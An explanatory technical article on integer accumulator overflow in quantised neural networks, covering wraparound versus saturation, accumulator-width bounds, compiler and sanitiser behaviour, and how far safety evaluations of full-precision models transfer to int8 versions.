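# Integer overflow in quantised neural networks and the transfer of safety evaluations from full-precision models

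## How a quantised network computes with integers

Quantisation represents a neural network's numbers as small integers, usually of 8 bits or fewer, each of which stands for a multiple of a fixed step. The original network, called the full-precision model, uses floating point, the format computers use for numbers with fractions. Developers quantise because small integers take up less memory and take less energy to multiply. In a true integer network, the processor adds up the products in a fixed-width register called the accumulator. If a sum does not fit in the register, it overflows, leaving a wrong number there, often one of the opposite sign, and the program usually continues without reporting an error. This also matters for safety testing because a developer can test a model in floating point and then release an integer version of it.

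### A dot product by hand

Most of a network's computation consists of dot products. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer and holds a grid of weights, which are numbers set during training. To produce one output, the processor multiplies each activation by its matching weight and adds the products. The number of products in this sum is the reduction depth, K. K is 4,096 in many layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, but three products are enough to show the method.

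Suppose the weights are 0.42, −0.90 and 0.17, and the activations are 1.5, 0.4 and 2.0. The exact dot product is 0.63 − 0.36 + 0.34 = 0.61. To compute it with integers, we need a scale for each list, which is the real-number size of one integer step. A signed 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127. Red Hat's *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization* (2026) works through a common recipe, which sets the scale to the largest magnitude in the list divided by 127. Dividing each value by its list's scale and rounding gives the integers.

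| | Real values | Scale | Integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.42, −0.90, 0.17 | 0.90 / 127 = 0.007087 | 59, −127, 24 |
| Activations | 1.5, 0.4, 2.0 | 2.0 / 127 = 0.015748 | 95, 25, 127 |

The three integer products are 5,605, −3,175 and 3,048. As they are added, the accumulator holds 5,605, then 2,430, and finally 5,478. The total was larger partway through than at the end, which matters in narrower registers. Multiplying 5,478 by both scales gives 0.611, and the small difference from 0.61 is rounding error.

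The scales come in only once, at the end, because they are the same for every term:

Σ (s_w · w_i)(s_x · x_i) = s_w · s_x · Σ w_i · x_i

Here w_i and x_i are the integers, and s_w and s_x are the two scales. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) explains that factoring out the scales lets the hardware do the whole sum in integers. It also limits how finely a developer can choose the scales. Each output has its own set of weights and its own accumulator, so each can have its own weight scale. The activations in one dot product have to share a scale, because no later step can undo separate scales once the products are added together. A single outlier can therefore erase the differences between smaller activations. In Red Hat's example, the activations 1.32, 0.75, 0.91 and 153.0 become 1, 1, 1 and 127.

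The recipe above spreads the integer steps evenly on both sides of zero, which wastes some of them if most values lie on one side. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses a second parameter, the zero point, the integer that represents real zero. A real value r and its integer q are related by r = S(q − Z), where S is the scale and Z is the zero point. For values between −0.50 and 2.05 and integers from 0 to 255, S is 0.01 and Z is 50, so 1.5 becomes 200 and 0 becomes exactly 50. Zero has to be exact because networks often pad the edges of their inputs with zeros. Zero points add correction terms to the dot product, but except in very small matrices these take little computation compared with the main sum of integer products.

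### From the accumulator to the next layer

Jacob and colleagues at Google describe the scheme used in TensorFlow Lite, a library for running networks on phones and other small devices. Weights and activations enter the layer as 8-bit integers. The product of two such integers can need 16 bits, and the accumulator has 32. The layer's bias, a constant added to each output, is also a 32-bit integer. Its scale is the product of the weight and activation scales, so the layer can add it directly to the accumulator. In the worked example, a bias of 0.05 becomes 448, and the total rises to 5,926.

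The remaining steps are called the epilogue. The next layer takes 8-bit integers with their own scale, say 0.01, so the processor multiplies the total by s_w · s_x / 0.01, or 0.01116. The result is 66.1, which rounds to 66 and represents 0.66, the correct answer to two decimals. Jacob and colleagues avoid floating point in this step by writing the multiplier as a number between one half and one times a negative power of two (here 0.714 × 2⁻⁶). They store the first factor as an integer and apply the second by shifting bits. Finally, the processor clamps the result, replacing any value outside the 8-bit range with the nearest end of that range. Clamping happens after the total is computed, so it cannot correct a total that has already overflowed in the accumulator.

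Servers for language models often return to floating point instead. *The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) examined int8 layers in which the GPU multiplies the 32-bit total by one scale for the token and one for the output channel, then rounds the result to bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Chen ran the same quantised model on the same GPU and serving engine, vLLM, and changed only the kernel, the routine that carries out the matrix multiplication. At 1.7 billion parameters, each kernel reproduced its own text bit for bit after a restart, but the two kernels never produced the same continuation in comparisons of 8, 16 and 64 sequences.

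The integer sums could not have caused the difference, because integer addition gives the same total in any order as long as nothing overflows, and Chen had checked that nothing did. Given identical integers, the two kernels' outputs differed by at most one bfloat16 step. Chen then repeated the comparisons with the weight scales rounded to powers of two, so that multiplying by them required no rounding, and the texts matched in all 8 sequences of one comparison and all 16 of the other. The difference therefore arose in the epilogue, where a change too small to notice in any one layer was enough to alter the model's text.

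### Three kinds of quantised model

People use "quantised" for three different computations, and only one of them has an integer accumulator.

Weight-only quantisation stores the weights as integers and converts them back to floating point before multiplying. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) describes the common 4-bit version, in which each weight takes 4 bits in memory but the multiplication runs in 16-bit floating point. Integer overflow cannot occur in this multiplication because it involves no integer sum.

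Simulated quantisation, also known as fake quantisation, rounds weights and activations to the values that the integer grid allows, but otherwise computes in floating point. Nagel and colleagues recommend it for trying out settings because it runs on ordinary training hardware and is much easier to set up than a test on the real device. It reproduces the rounding and the clipping of values that fall outside the grid, but not the accumulator, so a sum that would overflow on the device comes out correct in the simulation unless someone has programmed the overflow in.

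The worked example shows true int8 inference. The processor multiplies 8-bit integer weights by 8-bit integer activations and adds the products in an integer accumulator, which can overflow.

The name of a model file does not always show whether the model runs with quantised weights only or with quantised activations too. llama.cpp is an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers, and most of its users run quantised files, according to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026). Its format names, such as Q4_K, refer to how the file stores the weights, but the program can also quantise the activations. *Efficient Matrix Multiplication Algorithms for Quantized LLMs* (Gäßler, 2024), a talk by one of the program's core developers, describes code that does this on the fly and computes the dot products in int8. *Optimize Llama.cpp with Arm I8MM instruction* (Cai, 2025)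 describes the same method for Arm processors, with 8-bit inputs and 32-bit integer totals. In the Q8_0 format, every 32 values share a scale, so each integer total can cover only 32 products before the code has to apply a new scale.

### Where the scales come from

Post-training quantisation converts a trained network using little or no data and no further training. At 8 bits this is often enough, though a poor choice of scales can ruin a model. When Nagel and colleagues converted MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, its accuracy on the ImageNet test fell from 71.72% to 0.12%, about the same as guessing. This happened because the weights of different channels had very different ranges but shared one scale, not because of the accumulator. Giving each channel its own scale brought accuracy back to 70.65%.

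Quantisation-aware training simulates quantisation during training. The network computes its outputs with rounded values, while the training procedure keeps the underlying weights in floating point so that it can adjust them by small amounts. This takes more work and needs training data, but the network can adapt to the rounding, which helps most with small models and widths below 8 bits. The final training measurements still come from floating-point arithmetic, so the limits described above apply to them.

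Calibration means running sample inputs through a model to see how large its activations get, and choosing scales to fit. Widening the range clips fewer large values but makes every step coarser. Phone processors mostly work better with static scales, which the developer fixes in advance, because finding the maximum of each new vector takes time. *Quant.npu* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes seven or more vector instructions for just 128 values. Red Hat's int8 version of Llama 3.1 8B instead computes a new activation scale for every token. Red Hat still needed calibration data (512 samples of encyclopedia text) to decide how to smooth out the outliers and round the weights. If the samples differ greatly from users' inputs, these choices may protect the wrong parts of the network.

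### Why developers quantise, and why some want smaller accumulators

Quantisation saves memory. Red Hat's conversion shrank Llama 3.1 8B from 14.96 to 8.0 gigabytes. The result is slightly more than half the original size because the last layer stayed in 16 bits and the scales take up some room. The last layer's scores determine which token comes next, so a rounding error there can change the output directly.

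How much quantisation speeds up a model depends on the workload. A model that serves one user spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and smaller weights take less time to fetch. In the timings that Kadvani and colleagues collected, 4-bit weights made a 14-billion-parameter model 2.12 times as fast. At 256 simultaneous sequences, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Models with only their weights quantised still do that arithmetic in 16 bits, and another such model became only 1.02 times as fast. Integer multiplication can help there if the chip does it efficiently. Nagel and colleagues estimate that going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for stored values by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. Multiplying, adding and moving data use most of the energy of running a network, which is why phone makers build dedicated integer units.

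Support for int8 is less secure in data centres. In *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels*, Chen (2026) compared NVIDIA's published figures and found that the H200 and B200 chips run int8 as fast as FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, while the newer B300 runs it at about a thirtieth of the FP8 rate. In the version of vLLM that Chen checked in August 2026, an int8 model loads on a B300 without an error but by default fails at its first computation. True int8 inference remains important on phones, ordinary processors and many GPUs already in service, but NVIDIA's newest hardware is moving away from it.

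Once multiplications take little power and chip area, additions start to account for most of both. *WrapNet* (Ni, Chiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in its own circuit designs, an 8-bit multiplier uses about as much power and chip area as a 32-bit accumulator. With 3-bit activations and 1-bit weights, the accumulator uses more than ten times as much as the multiplier. *A2Q* (Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig, 2023) cites earlier work in which 16-bit accumulators raised throughput by up to a factor of two and 8-bit accumulators improved energy efficiency more than fourfold. However, these narrower accumulators hold a much smaller range of values. The maximum for a 16-bit signed register is 32,767, and two products of 127 × 127 already add up to 32,258. Adding a third makes the register wrap around to a negative number or, on hardware that saturates, stay at its maximum.

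### The version tested and the version released

A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves acceptably, for example by refusing harmful requests or classifying images correctly under difficult conditions. Strictly, the result applies only to the numerical version that the evaluator ran. It transfers if it also holds for another version, such as the int8 model on a customer's phone.

Safety results from a full-precision model may not hold after quantisation. Developers have reasons to assume that they do, since quantised models often score close to their originals on general benchmarks and a second round of safety tests takes time. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) describes pipelines that check general quality first, then reduce or postpone the safety tests if quality has held up. Some of the quantised models in that study passed the quality check even though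 their refusal of harmful requests collapsed. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) similarly finds that defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, can't be assumed to work after quantisation because they worked on the 32-bit model. The bit width alone is not enough to identify what was tested, because two models labelled INT4 can differ in their calibration data, in the layers left unquantised and in the kernels that run them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) would limit approval to the model, software, hardware and tasks that the developer measured.

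None of these warnings depends on overflow. Ordinary int8 inference with a 32-bit accumulator has a provable margin against overflow at current layer sizes, so if such a model behaves differently from its full-precision original, the rounding, calibration and epilogue are the first things to check. With a narrower accumulator, the sums themselves may overflow. A floating-point evaluation doesn't run those integer sums, so it is unclear how much its result applies to the integer model.

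## What a fixed-width register does when a sum is too large

An accumulator with P bits can hold 2^P different values. When a sum falls outside that range, hardware usually follows one of two rules. Under wraparound, the sum re-enters at the opposite end of the range. Under saturation, the register stays at its largest or smallest value. The two rules produce errors of different sizes, and they also give different results when a running sum leaves the range partway through and later comes back.

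### Two's complement and the wrap formula

Processors store signed integers in two's complement, which gives the top bit a negative value. The bits of an unsigned 8-bit integer are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In two's complement the top bit is worth −128 instead, so 10010110 means −106 rather than 150. A signed 8-bit register can hold values from −128 to 127, and a signed P-bit register can hold values from −2^(P−1) to 2^(P−1) − 1.

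This format lets one circuit add both signed and unsigned numbers. The circuit adds bit by bit, as in long addition, and drops any carry out of the top bit. Given 100 and 50, it produces 10010110, which is the correct answer, 150, in an unsigned register but −106 in a signed one.

For any true sum s, the register ends up holding

wrap(s) = ((s + 2^(P−1)) mod 2^P) − 2^(P−1)

where "mod 2^P" is the remainder after division by 2^P, always between 0 and 2^P − 1. For s = 150 and P = 8, the first step gives 150 + 128 = 278. The remainder after dividing by 256 is 22, and 22 − 128 = −106.

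In *Quantization of Deep Neural Networks for Accumulator-constrained Processors*, De Bruin, Zivkovic and Corporaal (2020) use an equivalent formula to imitate an integer accumulator in ordinary deep-learning software. They specify that the division rounds down, which matters for negative sums. C's remainder operator uses division that rounds toward zero, so with it the formula would leave a sum of −146 unchanged, even though −146 does not fit in 8 bits and the correct result is 110.

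Adding and then subtracting 2^(P−1) cancels out, and taking the remainder changes the sum by a multiple of 2^P, so the stored value is s − k · 2^P for some integer k, with k = 0 if the sum fits. The error is therefore a multiple of 2^P, which is 256 for an 8-bit register, 65,536 for a 16-bit one and about 4.3 billion for a 32-bit one. The register does not store k, so a value of −106 in an 8-bit register could have come from a sum of −106, 150 or 406.

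Errors of this size are much larger than rounding errors. In the dot product worked out earlier, one integer step stood for about 0.0001116, and rounding changed the answer by about 0.001. Suppose a layer with the same scales reaches a total of 40,000 in a 16-bit accumulator. The total should represent 4.46, but the register holds −25,536, which represents −2.85. If the next layer's activations have a scale of 0.01, as in that example, the epilogue clamps the wrapped total to −128, whereas it would have clamped the correct total to 127, at the opposite end of the range.

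The error also appears all at once. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) gives the smallest possible overflow in a signed 8-bit register, where 127 + 1 becomes −128. But the sign doesn't always change. In 16 bits, 70,000 wraps to 4,464, which looks like an ordinary total.

### When an overflow cancels out

In *Alternating Greedy Schedules* (2025), Natesh and Kung call an overflow persistent if the final total lies outside the register's range, and transient if only a partial sum does. The table shows how an 8-bit register handles three short sums.

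| Sum | True total | Register under wraparound | Register under saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 50 − 40 | 110 | 100, −106, 110 | 100, 127, 87 |
| 100 − 40 + 50 | 110 | 100, 60, 110 | 100, 60, 110 |
| 100 + 50 | 150 | 100, −106 | 100, 127 |

In the first sum, wraparound leaves the register 256 too low after two numbers. Subtracting 40 would then give −146, which is below the minimum, so the register wraps upward by 256. This cancels the first error, and the total is correct. The last sum ends at 150, which does not fit, so the error of 256 remains.

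The cancellation works for sums of any length. Suppose the true partial sum is a, so the register holds wrap(a), which differs from a by a multiple of 2^P. Adding the next product, b, does not change that difference, and wrapping the result can only add another multiple of 2^P. Therefore

wrap(wrap(a) + b) = wrap(a + b)

Applying this to each product in turn shows that the register ends at wrap(total), however many times it overflowed on the way. If the total fits, wrap(total) equals the total, so transient overflow doesn't change the result. The order of the additions doesn't change it either, because the true total is the same in any order. A persistent overflow therefore gives the same wrong answer every time. On wrapping hardware, the integer sums in Chen's two int8 kernels would have matched even if some had overflowed.

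Designers of digital filters use the same property. DSPRelated's *Two's Complement Wrap Around* shows it with three-bit numbers, which range from −4 to 3. Adding 3 + 3 wraps to −2, and subtracting 4 then wraps back to the correct answer, 2. For this reason, Chambers, Tantaratana and Bomar (2018), in *Digital Filters*, advise saturating only the completed sum. Compilers can also use the property. According to a note in the C++ standard, reproduced in a paper for the C++ standards committee (WG21), a compiler may regroup additions on a machine where overflow is reversible and raises no exception. If overflow does raise an exception, regrouping can cause an error that the original order would have avoided.

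Wraparound is also easy to simulate. A program can compute the whole dot product in floating point and apply the wrap formula once at the end, as long as the floating-point sum is exact. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every integer up to about 16.8 million. De Bruin and colleagues put their wrap operator after the layer's output, and Ni and colleagues also model overflow on the finished sum. Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig object in *Quantized Neural Networks for Low-Precision Accumulation with Guaranteed Overflow Avoidance* (2023) that working only with the finished sum misses overflows in the partial sums. The objection is correct for saturation but not for wraparound, because wrapping once at the end gives the same answer as wrapping at every step.

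The cancellation depends on the whole sum staying in registers of the same width. Suppose a program computes 100 + 50 in 8 bits, copies the result into a 16-bit register and subtracts 40 there. The copy preserves the wrapped value, −106, so the final answer is −146 instead of 110. Because −146 fits in 16 bits, no second wrap corrects the first. Converting a partial total to floating point has the same effect. In llama.cpp's Q8_0 format, for example, the total of each 32-product group has to fit in its integer register before the program applies the group's scale.

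Another exception arises when software packs several small numbers into one large register to do several additions at once. Ni and colleagues point out that, without special vector instructions, a carry out of one number spills into its neighbour. The number that overflowed may still end up correct, but the carry makes its neighbour wrong. One of their remedies is to leave an empty bit between the numbers to catch the carry.

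### Why order matters under saturation

Saturation avoids the jump to the other end of the range. For 100 + 50 it gives 127, which is wrong by 23, while wraparound is wrong by 256. This helps when overflow is persistent. In de Bruin and colleagues' test on LeNet5, a small digit-recognition network, saturation let them remove one or two more bits than wraparound did before accuracy collapsed.

The drawback is that the register permanently loses the excess 23. Adding −40 next takes it from 127 to 87, although the correct total of 110 would have fitted. Adding −40 before 50 keeps the register below its limit and gives the correct answer. Saturating addition is therefore not associative, meaning the result depends on how the additions are grouped.

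A model's developers often don't control the order in which the products are added. One kernel may add them from first to last, while another splits them among parallel units and combines the subtotals. Such differences between kernels are a more likely reason for the order to vary than out-of-order execution, which Colbert and colleagues also name. A processor that runs instructions out of order to save time still has to return the result that the program's own order would give.

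To measure the effect of addition order, Colbert and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on black-and-white images of handwritten digits. Each dot product adds 784 products of an 8-bit weight and a 1-bit input. They shuffled the additions at random, clipped the running total to the accumulator's range after every addition, and recorded the classifier's accuracy and the average error in its output scores. With the same weights and images, these values varied across the shuffled orders, whereas clipping only the final total gave a single accuracy and a single error. The experiment confirms that order can affect a network's output, but a one-layer classifier is too simple to show how large the effect would be in a modern network.

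Natesh and Kung's results suggest that these transient errors can substantially reduce accuracy even when they are rare. They trained a similar classifier with 8-bit weights and activations and clipped its sums. With accumulators of 13 to 16 bits, only 3% to 24% of the overflows were transient. Correcting only the transient overflows, while still clipping the persistent ones, raised accuracy from 10% to 40%.

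They also prove that transient overflow is always avoidable if each product fits in the register by itself. Their method adds positive products until the next one would overflow, then negative products until the next one would overflow, and repeats. If the total fits, this adds every product without the running sum leaving the register's range. Reordering the products this way gives the correct total on a saturating register but is unnecessary on a wrapping register, where the total is correct in any order.

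Ideally, an accumulator would wrap during the sum and saturate at the end, as Chambers and colleagues recommend for filters. To do this, the hardware must detect when the final total is out of range. It can't do so from the wrapped bits alone, so the accumulator needs more bits than the result's format.

### Whether every partial sum has to fit

Colbert and colleagues require the accumulator to be wide enough for every partial sum and the final total. With wraparound, only the final total has to fit. De Bruin and colleagues use this looser condition in one of their three methods for choosing bit widths, which leaves more bits for the weights and activations. This method was at least as accurate as the two stricter ones in all their tests. They still call it potentially unsafe, because they estimate the largest total from sample images and a new image could produce a larger one.

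For a guarantee that covers every possible input, the two conditions are equivalent, because any partial sum can become a final total if the remaining activations are zero. A register wide enough for every possible final total is therefore wide enough for every possible partial sum. Suppose 100, 50 and −40 are the products of three fixed weights with three activations. The overflow at 150 is transient, but another input could have the same first two activations and a zero for the third, which would make the total 150 and the overflow persistent.

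The looser condition saves bits only if designers rely on the totals they expect to see. A transient overflow during testing is therefore a warning, even if the hardware wraps and the answer was correct, because some combination of activations would make that overflow persistent. Real inputs may never produce that combination.

### Why nothing reports the error

When a floating-point result is too large to represent, it usually becomes infinity, a special value distinct from every ordinary number. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives another special value, NaN ("not a number"), and almost any further arithmetic with NaN gives NaN again. A developer can search a network's outputs for these values as evidence of overflow.

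WG21's paper on two's complement specifies that every combination of bits represents an ordinary integer, so no pattern is left over to mark an error. If the register saturates, a developer can look for overflow by counting how often it sits at its limit, though a correct total may also land there. A wrapped total can fall anywhere in the range, so its value doesn't show that the sum overflowed.

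Processors often report overflow separately when they add a single pair of numbers. The ordinary ADD instruction on x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use, sets an overflow flag that the program can check, according to c9x.me's *x86 Instruction Set Reference*. But neural networks mostly use vector instructions, which add many pairs of numbers at once. The wrapping vector additions on x86 set no overflow flag, so software must keep the numbers in range, according to the reference page *PADDB/PADDW/PADDD/PADDQ*. Even the version for 64-bit numbers keeps only the low 64 bits and ignores the carry.

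Signalling an error at every overflow would produce false alarms on wrapping hardware, because some overflows are transient and the final sum is still correct.

### Signed overflow in C and C++

Much of the code that runs neural networks on ordinary processors is written in C or C++. In both languages, unsigned integers wrap around by definition, but signed overflow is undefined behaviour, which means the language standards don't specify what the program will do. GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* warns that the program may crash or write outside its own memory, and that the misbehaviour can begin before the overflow.

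Signed overflow remains undefined in C and C++, even though both languages now require two's complement. The WG21 paper originally proposed that signed overflow should wrap, but the committee resisted. In a poll that allowed several answers, 14 members voted to keep it undefined and 4 voted for wrapping. One reason was speed, since compilers can simplify a program more if they can assume overflow never happens. Another was data from Google suggesting that over 90% of overflows are bugs, which wrapping would not have fixed. The question is still open. A contributor to the ISO C++ proposals mailing list (2025) suggested making signed overflow an official error that wraps unless the program stops, with a separate integer type for programmers who want wrapping.

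In practice, a signed sum in compiled code often wraps because the processor's add instruction wraps. But the compiler may assume that signed overflow never happens and delete a programmer's check for it, such as a test of whether adding a positive number to the total gives a smaller result. GCC and similar compilers have an option, `-fwrapv`, that makes signed overflow wrap reliably.

C converts integers smaller than `int`, which is usually 32 bits, to `int` before adding them. If a program accumulates its total in a 16-bit variable, each addition therefore happens in 32 bits and doesn't overflow. The error occurs when the program stores a result that is too large back into 16 bits. GNU notes that this conversion usually wraps without warning, and WG21's paper makes wrapping the rule for this conversion in C++.

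### What sanitisers can catch

LLVM's UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) is a compiler feature that adds error checks to a program as it runs. It can check for signed overflow, even with `-fwrapv` on, and by default it prints a message and lets the program continue. Its standard group of checks would miss the 16-bit total above, because storing a number in a smaller variable is not undefined behaviour. A separate option, `-fsanitize=implicit-conversion`, reports conversions that lose data, unless the programmer wrote them explicitly.

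Vector code is harder to check. In 2015 a developer asked on an LLVM mailing list why UBSan's signed-overflow option ignored vector operations. Regehr replied in *Dynamic detection of signed integer overflow* (2015) that UBSan was meant to check the rules of C, which has no vectors. UBSan's documentation still lists no check for vector arithmetic.

A signed-overflow check for vectors would not catch every wrapped sum, because programmers usually reach the processor's vector instructions through special functions called intrinsics, and some of these add the numbers as unsigned. In the header file for Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, the intrinsic that adds eight 32-bit integers first converts them to unsigned numbers, and according to a comment, "overflow is ignored". Kretz (2023) noted on a GCC mailing list that GCC implements the equivalent four-integer function in the same way, so it would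 still wrap even if UBSan checked signed vectors. Aaron Ballman (2021), in *Lacking a definition of overflow*, quotes a note in the C++ standard that unsigned arithmetic "does not overflow". By that definition, a vector sum computed this way can wrap to the wrong sign without overflowing, so a sanitiser would have no overflow to report.

A developer can still write a plain version of the same layer that adds one term at a time in signed 32-bit integers, and run it under UBSan. This catches any running sum that leaves the 32-bit range, even if later additions would have brought it back. But a clean result applies only to that version's order of additions and register width. If the vector kernel first collects partial sums in 16 bits, those sums can overflow even when the 32-bit version doesn't.

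## How wide an accumulator must be

An accumulator is safe if it can hold the largest total that any input could produce. It can then hold every partial sum too, since any partial sum can become a final total. A designer who knows only the number formats has to assume that every weight and activation takes its most extreme value. Knowing the trained weights rules out many of the totals this assumption allows, so the accumulator can often be narrower.

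### What the number formats guarantee

A signed 8-bit integer has a magnitude of at most 128, so the product of two has a magnitude of at most 16,384. The total is largest when all K products reach that size with the same sign. For signed M-bit weights and signed N-bit activations, every possible total fits in a P-bit register if

K · 2^(M−1) · 2^(N−1) ≤ 2^(P−1) − 1

Colbert and colleagues derive this data-type bound in their A2Q work. Each extra bit in the weights or activations, and each doubling of K, adds one bit to the accumulator.

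With signed 8-bit operands and K = 4,096, as in many layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest possible sum is 4,096 × 16,384 = 67,108,864. A signed 27-bit register holds values only up to 67,108,863, so guaranteeing no overflow takes 28 bits. The sum reaches 67,108,864 only if every weight and activation is −128. If the quantiser never produces −128, as in the recipe from the worked example, each product is at most 16,129 and 27 bits are enough.

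The same inequality gives the largest safe K for a 32-bit accumulator:

| Range of the two operands | Largest product (magnitude) | Largest safe K |
|---|---|---|
| −128 to 127 for both | 16,384 | 131,071 |
| −128 to 127 and −127 to 127 | 16,256 | 132,104 |
| −127 to 127 for both | 16,129 | 133,144 |
| 0 to 255 and −128 to 127 | 32,640 | 65,793 |

At K = 131,072, the largest possible sum for two full-range signed operands is 2^31, one more than the register's maximum. Unsigned activations (last row) are common after layers that replace negative values with zero. They roughly halve the safe depth because their magnitude can reach 255 instead of 128.

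These figures do not allow for a bias. In the TensorFlow Lite scheme the bias is added to the same accumulator, so a designer has to subtract its magnitude from the register's range first. In the worked example that magnitude was only 448, but the format allows the bias to be any 32-bit integer.

With 8-bit operands, a 16-bit accumulator can overflow at the third product. It can overflow at the second if both products are −128 × −128, because their sum is 32,768, one more than the accumulator's maximum. A designer relying only on bit widths to guarantee that a sum of 4,096 products fits in 16 bits would have to cut both weights and activations to 2 bits.

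### What the weights add

The weights don't change after deployment, so only the activations are unknown. Suppose no activation has a magnitude above x_max. Then

|Σ w_i · x_i| ≤ Σ |w_i| · |x_i| ≤ x_max · Σ |w_i|

The first step holds because products of opposite sign can only reduce the total. The second replaces every activation with the largest one. The sum of the weights' absolute values, Σ |w_i|, is their l1 norm, written ‖w‖₁. The total therefore fits if

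x_max · ‖w‖₁ ≤ 2^(P−1) − 1

The three weights in the worked example were 59, −127 and 24, with an l1 norm of 210. With signed 8-bit activations, the total can reach at most 128 × 210 = 26,880, so a 16-bit register is safe for every input. The data-type bound is 3 × 16,384 = 49,152, which would require 17 bits. The running total in the example never exceeded 5,605, which fits in 14 bits, but other activations could have made it larger.

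K does not appear in the l1 bound, so a weight of zero adds nothing to it. For 4,096 weights with an average magnitude of 30, the norm is 122,880 and the largest possible total is about 15.7 million, which takes 25 bits instead of 28. Since each output has its own weights and its own accumulator, the designer has to calculate the norm for every output, and the largest norm determines the width for the layer.

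The bound is very restrictive at 16 bits. With unsigned 8-bit activations, the norm can be at most 32,767 / 255, or about 128. A single weight of −128 reaches this limit. Every non-zero integer weight adds at least 1 to the norm, so in a layer with 4,096 weights per output, at most 128 of those weights could be non-zero.

### Weights that sum to zero

The l1 bound covers the case in which all the products have the same sign. Unsigned activations can't cause that if some weights are positive and others negative, because each nonzero product has the sign of its weight. The total is largest when the input is 255 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative.

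If the weights sum to zero, the positive ones make up exactly half of the l1 norm. The largest total is then 255 · ‖w‖₁ / 2, and the smallest is the same number with a minus sign. For N-bit activations, *A2Q+*, a follow-up by Colbert and colleagues, proves that the total fits if

‖w‖₁ ≤ (2^P − 2) / (2^N − 1)

For a 16-bit accumulator and 8-bit activations, the limit on the l1 norm of weights that sum to zero is 65,534 / 255, or about 257. The weights 100, −60 and −40 have a norm of 200, so they are within the limit. With unsigned activations, their total can't go beyond 25,500 in either direction. The ordinary l1 bound allows for a total of 255 × 200 = 51,000, which would not fit.

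When the weights sum to zero, the limit is the same for signed activations (−128 to 127) as for unsigned ones (0 to 255), because adding the same number to every activation doesn't change the dot product. Making the weights sum to zero helps signed activations very little, however, because their ordinary bound is already close to 257.

| 8-bit activations, 16-bit accumulator | Largest l1 norm, any weights | Largest l1 norm, weights summing to zero |
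|---|---|---|
| Unsigned (0 to 255) | 128.5 | 257.0 |
| Signed (−128 to 127) | 256.0 | 257.0 |

The gain grows as activations get narrower. Colbert and colleagues calculate that it reaches a factor of four for unsigned activations and two for signed ones.

Making integer weights sum to exactly zero is awkward because rounding each weight changes the sum. In *Accumulator-Aware Post-Training Quantization for Large Language Models*, Colbert, Franco and colleagues (2024) instead limit the total magnitude of the positive weights and of the negative weights separately. With unsigned 8-bit activations and a 16-bit accumulator, neither total may exceed about 128. This gives the same guarantee without requiring the two totals to be equal.

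Even with a norm of 257, more than 93% of 4,096 weights would be zero. Few ordinary int8 layers could meet that limit by chance, so developers who want to guarantee that a sum of this length fits in 16 bits have to train or adjust the network to meet it.

### What int8 language models actually reach

In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen calculated the exact accumulator totals in every int8 layer of two Qwen3 language models, using fixed passages of encyclopedia text. The 1.7-billion-parameter model has 196 int8 layers, and the 8-billion-parameter model has 252.

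The quantiser divided by 127.5 rather than 127, so some weights became −128. The recorded activations stayed between −127 and 127, so the largest possible product was 128 × 127 = 16,256. The deepest layer sums K = 12,288 products, so its largest possible total is about 200 million, less than a tenth of what a 32-bit accumulator can hold. Activations of −128 would barely change this margin.

These layers cannot overflow a 32-bit accumulator in any kernel that keeps the whole sum in 32 bits, whatever text a user enters. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) uses the condition 16,256 · K < 2^31, where K is the layer's depth, as a routine check on each layer. A developer can run this check without test data because it needs only the depth. Chen also tested the GPU's integer multiplication on matrices filled with extreme values, at depths up to 32,768, and the results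 matched a 64-bit calculation.

The totals Chen observed were far below even the worst case. The largest was 2,374,517, about 1/900 of the register's limit. Only 147 products of the maximum size would exceed this total, but sums stay small because most weights and activations are well short of their extremes and products of opposite sign cancel. The larger model's maximum was lower, at about 1.6 million.

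The largest observed total fits in 23 bits, while guaranteeing no overflow based on the number formats requires 29 bits at K = 12,288. A designer could therefore argue for a narrower accumulator, since the extra bits cover totals that may never occur. A 24-bit accumulator, five bits narrower than the guarantee requires, would have held every final total in Chen's test. Colbert and colleagues object that estimates based on observed totals depend on knowing what inputs the model will receive, which developers often don't know, and that relying on these estimates can create vulnerabilities. This objection is strongest for a model open to the public, since some users will choose inputs that look nothing like encyclopedia text.

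A 16-bit accumulator would be too narrow even for the measured total of 2,374,517, which is about 72 times the largest value a signed 16-bit register can hold. The overflow would be persistent because this is a final total.

### Narrow tiles and packed registers

Some kernels divide a long dot product into groups called tiles, add up each tile in a 16-bit inner accumulator, and combine the tile totals in a wider outer one. Colbert and colleagues cite a test in which 16-bit accumulation in tiles of 64 products doubled throughput compared with 32-bit accumulation, but without a guarantee against overflow. With full-range signed 8-bit operands, 64 products can sum to as much as 1,048,576, which requires a 22-bit signed accumulator.

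The outer accumulator is easier to size. If tiles of T products each fit in P_I bits, the outer width P_O has to be

P_O = P_I + log₂(K / T), rounded up

For K = 4,096 and tiles of 128 products, there are 32 tile totals to add. The outer accumulator therefore needs five more bits than the inner one, or 21 if the inner one has 16. A 32-bit outer register is more than wide enough, but it can't correct a tile total that has already overflowed in the inner accumulator.

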